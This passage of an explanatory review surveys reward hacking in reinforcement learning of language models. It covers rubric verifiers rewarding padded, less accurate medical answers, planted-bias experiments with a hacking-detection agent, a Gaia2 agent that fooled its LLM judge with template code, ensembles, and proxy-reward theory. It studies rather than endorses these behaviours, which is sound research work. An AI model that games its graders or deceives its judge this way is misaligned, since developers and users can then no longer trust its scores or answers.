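| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's own figures, although its text has "a quarter"). The training reward kept rising, as in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues. The model still finished well above its starting score.

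The panel is also fallible. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong verifier scored just over 80 in both domains, and the weak one about 75. Some of the disagreements counted as the strong verifier's mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

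### The mistakes that earned credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier accepted a criterion and the panel unanimously rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial matches (36.0%).** A criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, this would be an answer that shows the calculation but never mentions the lower dose.
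- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required statement, but the verifier infers it. An answer might recommend 150 mEq without explaining why, and still get credit for the explanation.
- **Imprecise matches (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point. A general paragraph about treating acidosis might get credit for the formula.

Partial matches were common even though the verifier was instructed to accept a criterion only if every part of it held. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. A stronger verifier of the same sort would presumably make fewer mistakes but still make all three types. Writing criteria with one checkable part each might reduce partial matches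 more, though the study didn't test this.

### When the verifier is right and the answer is worse

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer, because it checks only what the rubric mentions. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong verifier. They showed the panel both models' answers to 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

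In 432 cases, a majority of judges chose a winner both with and without the rubric. In 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, and the reverse happened in eight. The judges' 1-to-7 ratings without the rubric show where the trained model had got worse.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
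| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by about a point, and every other score fell. This resembles the padding in Meta's ablation, except that here factual correctness also fell. The Meta reward fact-checks every claim, whereas a typical rubric checks only the points it lists, so a false statement on any other point often doesn't lower the score.

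The size of the judges' preference depends partly on their instructions. For judging without a rubric, the researchers told them to count false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, up from 2,086, so the instructions described almost exactly the kind of answer that training had produced. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but judges who weren't told to mark down long answers with several errors might have preferred the original model less often. The comparison also included no human readers.

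Overall quality fell less with the strong verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (The paper's chart for these four runs uses GPT-5.4 alone, which may be why 0.95 differs slightly from the fall in the table.) But even in science with the strong verifier, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model's.

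### Rubrics mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding the presence of content far more than the absence of faults. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into types. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, had 90.2% of the total weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something had 8.6%.

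During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The largest single gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can achieve this gain by adding the same advice to see a doctor to every answer.

The model may write so much because it isn't given the rubric. When the researchers put the rubric into the original model's instructions, the panel scored its medical answers at about 75%. The model trained with the weak verifier never scored above 38% without the rubric. The original model could evidently produce most of the content the rubrics required once it had the list of points. Without that list, a model can cover more of the points by mentioning everything that might be on it.

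The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. For the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more of the presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting these criteria was not related to the share of claims that were false. This suggests that longer answers have more errors mainly because they make more claims. Meeting the criteria about faults was not related to length.

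The researchers also compared the two models on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They describe the smaller effect as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns faults. But the same model, trained on the original rubrics, was used here, and the judges rated its answers without seeing any rubric. The HealthBench criteria therefore could not have affected the result, and the difference more likely comes from the questions. Training a second model on rebalanced rubrics would be a direct test, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave as a next step. They also ran each setting only once, so the results don't show how much training varies by chance.

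### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a verifier's preferences a model is exploiting, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which the answer is known. One judge grades the response against its rubric. A second judge looks for a chosen feature that has nothing to do with quality, and the training reward is

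R = rubric score + 0.5 × [1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0].

The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They counted it as starting at the step when the bonus had made the training reward diverge from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

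| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value below 1 means that the feature was less common in successful answers. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, probably because ordinary training on the rubric initially discouraged them. With only six runs, this pattern is tentative, but if it holds, a short pilot run could miss the exploits that conflict most with good work, because they appear last.

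Late exploits can still do harm. The untrained model scored 42.8% on HealthBench, and the model trained on it without a planted feature scored 47.4%. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1%, worse than with no training. The two that learned to use certain words or blessings scored 44.4% and 43.2%, losing most of the benefit of training.

A longer rubric would do little about a bias like this unless one of its criteria named the feature it favors and carried a lot of weight. If rubric scores run from 0 to 1, a criterion against self-praise with a tenth of the total weight removes 0.1, but the bonus for self-praise is 0.5. Real preferences are presumably weaker and more mixed than the planted ones, so the test is better evidence of how exploits develop than of how common they are.

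Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that uses training logs to find when hacking began. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was and then narrowed down when it began. The best version's estimates were an average of 20 steps away from the reference step. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. A developer could use such an agent to discover which criterion is missing, although the paper doesn't test repairs.

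### An exploit that one extra check stopped

Adding a criterion can work well when the exploit is easy to recognise. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's ID, and uses an LLM judge for free text such as the body of a message.

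When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to deceive the judge on search tasks. The only checked action in these tasks is a message that gives the user the answer. The agent instead sent increasingly complicated strings of template code, which the judge accepted. In one published example, the agent promises to name the user's most frequent contact but then writes only nested conditions. The researchers report that adding a check on the style of the text, the same for every task, stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking.

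They give no figures for the experiment, so the evidence is anecdotal. Every exploiting message had the same obvious fault, which the check could catch without knowing the right answer, whereas the medical answers that lost accuracy and focus shared no such fault. The final Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 agent runs, compared with 72% for an LLM judge that handled everything. But the agents in those runs had not necessarily trained against the verifier, and the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show that such training can make a large difference.

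### Penalties and vetoes

Adding penalties for bad properties, an obvious repair for rubrics that mostly reward content, did not raise the score in the available test. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without pitfall criteria in their rubrics. They suggest that a language model finds it hard to predict which errors will matter, so the pitfalls it wrote may have been too vague.

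Wording may have been another problem. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfall criteria positively, so that satisfying one earned credit. But the published pitfall for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the fault. If criteria like this entered the weighted sum unchanged, the model would have earned credit for leaving out a warning.

The study by Mahmoud and colleagues can't show whether penalties help, because every criterion in its training data had a positive weight. But its figures show how heavy penalties would need to be. The trained model's gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points of reward (14.9 × 0.902). The fault criteria the original model met were worth only 4.4 points (51.6 × 0.086), so the trained model could have failed all of them and still scored 9 points higher than the original.

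*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula that includes negative weights and keeps the total from falling below zero. This leaves a gap for very poor answers, because once the score is zero, further faults don't lower it.

A veto, which is a gate on a single criterion, is stronger than a penalty because credit from other criteria can't make up for it. If the bicarbonate rubric gave zero to any answer that recommended an unsafe dose, the dangerous answer would score 0 with either verifier and the safe one would still score 0.49. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a related design that groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it is met.

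If the verifier receives such a group of criteria as one question, it may accept an answer that meets only some of them, which was the most common mistake in the Scale AI study. Judging each criterion separately and letting a program combine the verdicts should be safer, though an answer would then lose credit for the whole group if the verifier wrongly rejected it on one criterion.

The University of Washington's binary reward works much like a veto on factual errors, and its results have been mixed. A veto also can't help with faults missing from the checklist.

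Rubrics can work alongside an objective check. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps when the final answer happens to be right. It also reports a study in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Changing the criteria during training

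A fixed rubric can become outdated as the model finds new ways to satisfy it. Wang, Hao and colleagues mention two possible responses from 2025. One revises the rubric during training, and the other, used for a research assistant called DR Tulu, adds negative constraints. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts its rubric to the model's own answers and counts evidence for a statement as part of the credit, so mentioning a point is not enough. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak rubrics before training begins, which removes faults that are visible in advance. The two could work together, with *MetaRubric* adapting the repaired rubric to the model's answers during training.

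Another method needs fewer resources and keeps the same criteria but makes them less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards were still comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore brings no reward when that criterion is missing. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested a version that removes similar criteria together.

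They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on prompts from other datasets. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns average the scores from steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Best score, full rubric | Best score, 50% dropout | Late score, full rubric | Late score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
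| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best score would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the dropout model averaged late in training. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so we can't tell from its scores whether dropout reduced padding or errors that the rubrics didn't mention.

The weak verifier's reward keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four of their runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the panel also scores answers using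 the rubric, so the signal can't show when answers begin to get worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

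## When do several imperfect scores protect each other, and when do they fail together?

Imperfect scores protect each other when a bad answer that scores well on one scores poorly on another. They fail together when the same bad answer scores well on all of them, or when training damages a quality that none of them measures. It is hard to predict which will happen. In one study of code generation, adding the same reward components lowered one model's score on a hard benchmark and raised another model's.

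### Two ways to have more than one score

An ensemble combines several estimates of the same quality, such as five reward models that all predict human preferences, while a composite reward combines estimates of different qualities, such as precision and relevance.

An ensemble can catch a mistake that only some of its members make. If one grader overrates an answer and the other four don't, their disagreement signals a possible error. But an ensemble of fact-checkers can't detect that an accurate answer is off topic. A composite with a relevance score can, but it has little protection against errors within a single component. If the fact-checker accepts a false claim, Meta's relevance judge won't correct it, because it is prompted not to verify facts.

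Penalizing disagreement makes sense for an ensemble, where the scores estimate the same quality, because when two of them differ, at least one is wrong. It doesn't make sense for a composite, because a response can be precise but irrelevant, so a high precision score and a low relevance score may both be right.

### Five graders trained on the same data

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. The first takes their mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so an answer loses reward if the graders disagree about it. The next table applies the three rules to invented scores from five graders, with the variance multiplied by 0.5.

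| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fools one grader | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Fools all five | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one grader above the sound answer, while the other two rules rank the sound answer higher. No rule helps with the last answer, because the graders agree about it.

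Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, using a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the true score. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. They trained five smaller proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They also ran the tests with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree.

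They first sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies did about 30% better than a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% better when they were noisy. Over-optimisation did not appear with the two cautious rules, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without making the model notably worse. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model considerably worse. The ensembles still helped with larger proxies or more training data.

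This design leaves out an important source of shared error, consistent bias in the labels. The gold model both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so the labels matched the true score except for the random flips. Human raters can be consistently biased, for example by favouring long or confident answers. Five reward models trained on their choices would probably all learn the same preference, so their agreement would be misleading.

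*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because every member makes some of the same errors. Graders of different quality can also have similar weaknesses. In the Scale AI study of rubrics, a weak verifier and a much stronger one made the same three types of mistake in almost the same proportions, though not necessarily on the same answers.

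Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe a 2024 method that averages the parameters of several reward models, instead of their scores, to smooth out errors peculiar to one model. In their own language-model experiment, an ensemble used as a baseline improved the true reward only slightly.

### Paying for one task when two matter

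Composite rewards have a different problem, which economists have studied in workers' pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when workers have several tasks, paying them for measurable results draws effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure.

Suppose an employee divides ten hours between selling, which the employer can count, and training new colleagues, which nobody records. The output of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less. The employee values each unit of either output at 1, and the employer adds a bonus of b for each unit of sales. The employee gets the most value by splitting the time between selling and training in the ratio (1 + b)² to 1.

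| Bonus | Hours selling | Hours training | Sales output | Training output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

A larger bonus raises sales but lowers total output. If the employer values both tasks equally, the best bonus here is zero, even before counting its cost.

This happens because the employee has only ten hours to split between the two tasks. If the bonus led the employee to work longer without spending less time on training, total output would rise. If new colleagues learned by watching the employee sell, paying for sales would improve both sales and training.

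The qualities of a written answer can compete with or support each other. Giving detail more weight in Meta's reward led to more supported claims but a lower win rate. Training on precision alone also increased the number of supported claims, so precision and detail did not compete in that run.

### What a theorem about finite evaluation proves

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic argument to AI training. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

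- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The model has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that the model behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the reward and the developer's true goal. If a quality has true weight w and reward weight r, the model acts as though its weight were

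s × r + (1 − s) × w,

where s, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the reward. For an unmeasured quality, r is zero.

From this they prove that the model never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and usually puts in less. Its overall quality is also lower than the best it could achieve with the same resources. They acknowledge that the loss is smaller when effort spent on a measured quality also improves a related unmeasured one.

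The theorem compares a trained model with an ideal one, so it doesn't show whether a developer should add a component. Wang and Huang recommend covering more qualities, but they give only an informal argument for this. In their model, adding a component can help or hurt. The next calculation, which is not in the paper, uses three equally important qualities, square-root outputs as in the employee example, and s = 0.5.

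| Reward weights | Effort on each quality | Overall quality, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 94% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 44%, 44%, 11% | 96% |
| 1, 3, 0 | 19%, 76%, 5% | 88% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% |

Adding a second component with a weight of 1 improves overall quality, although the model puts less effort into the third quality, which is still unmeasured. Raising the second component's weight to 3 makes overall quality lower than it was with only one component.

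Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict which qualities a model will overdo. The index predicts too much effort on any measured quality whose reward weight exceeds its true weight. This does not hold in general, because the effort also depends on the other weights. If the first quality in the third row had a reward weight of 1.2, the index would predict too much effort on it, but the model would put only 22% of its effort there, below the ideal 33%.

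The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as covering more qualities. Wang and Huang answer the objection that a single judge could assess everything by arguing that one number gives the model only one dimension of feedback. The same argument would apply to any composite reward that adds its components into a single total, including their own, which is a weighted sum of the measured qualities.

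A second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools. It assumes that every tool adds at least one quality to check, and that some pairs of tools add another. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one, an agent with 10 tools has 55 qualities and an agent with 100 tools has 5,050. A developer limited to five checks per tool could cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools are added. Their assumptions do imply that coverage falls, but not that the harm keeps growing, because the unchecked interactions might matter very little. The paper reports no experiments.

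### How far a correlation can be trusted

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider how far training can go before a proxy stops being reliable. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the behaviour of a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

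One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. In ordinary driving, journeys take less time when the average speed is higher. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the usual one because it counts only a fall below the starting point. It would exclude the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak verifier, which got worse late in training but stayed above its original HealthBench score.

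The definition leads to a guarantee. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It penalises unusual text more heavily than KL divergence does. A response that is ten times as likely as before adds 9 to the sum being averaged, compared with 2.3 for KL.

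With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 if χ² is 1, and −0.25 if χ² is 4. A negative figure means that true quality could have fallen despite the correlation, not that it has.

The same formula shows how a second score can help. Suppose each score equals the true reward plus an independent error with the same variance as the true reward. One score has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, the average of two has 0.82, and the average of four has 0.89. If all the scores make identical errors, the correlation stays at 0.71 however many are averaged. These correlations describe the base model's answers, though. Two graders may make unrelated errors on ordinary answers and still both overrate a long, polished answer full of marginal facts. The base model seldom writes such answers, but training can make them common.

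Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared divergence penalties, using a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented reward hacking, and the difference between them was small.

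In a simulation of insulin dosing, the choice of what to penalise made more difference. Penalising changes in individual doses did not improve on the base policy, because small changes could add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the whole pattern of doses and glucose levels worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they could differ for an agent that takes many steps.

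### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu and colleagues train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them, an approach called max-min optimisation. In the same units as before, the policy maximises

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the earlier formula.

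The table compares max-min training with ORPO, the algorithm from Laidlaw and colleagues. A score of 0 means no change from the starting policy. In the language-model test, the proxy had 70 million parameters and the model that supplied the true reward had 8 billion.

| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
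| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training optimises the worst case, and its worst case was better in every test. But its true reward was lower in three of the five tests, and about a third lower for the language model. The method guards against poor results under many possible true rewards, which can reduce quality on the actual one.

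A second version of the method resembles a composite reward with uncertain weights. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and trains against the worst set of weights. In the traffic test, the proxy's features were speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. When Liu and colleagues calculated the worst case from those features, the policy scored 0.20, better than the starting policy. The worst case fell to −0.12 when they replaced speed with commuting time, which the true reward uses. In the pandemic test, the worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17 when they included political cost, which the proxy leaves out. Training against the worst weights therefore only partly protected the policy against a missing component.

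Both versions also require a value for r, which a developer can't measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

### The same components help one model and hurt another

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, tested composite rewards on two diffusion language models that write code, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. The basic reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. The researchers added up to four other scores:

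- Format is 1 if a script can extract code from the response.
- Syntax is 1 if the code parses.
- Static checking is a score from Pylint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style without running the code.
- Similarity measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution.

The table shows results on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of three benchmarks. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test.

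| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests + format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests + format + syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Tests + format + syntax + similarity | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Tests + format + syntax + static checking | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

Every addition hurt DiffuCoder but helped Dream-Coder at least slightly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that DiffuCoder was already learning from the unit tests, so the other scores interfered. Dream-Coder, in their account, passed too few tests to learn much from them, so it benefited from feedback on simpler goals. This is plausible, but they also show that DiffuCoder's unit-test reward stayed near zero throughout training, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

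The researchers also found that the total reward rose mainly because of the easy components, while the unit-test score hardly improved. But a component's contribution to the total is a poor measure of its influence. They used a variant of GRPO, so a score that every response earns has no effect on the advantages. The format score approached 1 early in training, so it should have mattered little after that.

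That makes DiffuCoder's fall from 14.9 to 8.9 after adding the format score hard to explain. Training on the format score alone gave 14.0, so each reward worked much better alone than the two did together. All the runs used the same random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The choice of training problems also mattered. The results in the table come from training on hard problems. When DiffuCoder was trained on medium-difficulty problems, its best LiveCodeBench score, 16.2, came from a composite reward.

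### Lenient graders and padded explanations

Unit tests can miss bugs, and even a larger reward model only approximates human judgement. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The language model must state the decision and cite the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program can work out which ones determined each decision.

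The true reward is based on F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those three has an F1 of 1. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features still has a recall of 1, but its precision is 3/8 and its F1 is 0.55. A grader that measures only recall gives both explanations the same score, and so does a sufficiency grader, which checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision.

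The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several flawed graders, while the exact program measured the true reward. The score before training was 0.731.

| Grader used in training | Grader's own final score | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

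The sufficiency and recall graders led the model to pad its explanations. In the two sufficiency runs, it ended up citing 7.5 and 8.6 features on average. Its explanations did not become unusually long, so a length penalty would probably not have penalized the padding. The two components of the exact reward can protect each other because recall discourages the model from citing too little, while precision discourages it from citing everything.

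The grader that checked only the decision failed in another way, because nearly every response stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards within each group were equal and the model learned nothing. Random errors in a grader weakened learning but didn't cause padding. Neither a grader that confused closely related features nor an LLM judge did much harm.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with known faults and measured how often each grader scored the worse of two explanations higher. The recall grader did so 13% of the time and a grader with random errors 14%, but only the recall grader was lenient in a consistent way that the model could learn to use. In the original set of runs, lenient graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same error rate.

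The sufficiency grader did worse than the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the amount of damage varied too much to confirm a particular ratio. All the main experiments had small models explain access rules, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of writing.

Graders that wrongly reject correct answers can also do harm. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of arithmetic problems in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model can't learn to produce the wrong answers a grader will accept if the grader accepts them at random.

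VeriScore, which Meta uses in its reward for factual writing, is too strict about true but obscure claims and too lenient about trivial ones. The models trained without a relevance judge learned to add more trivial claims.
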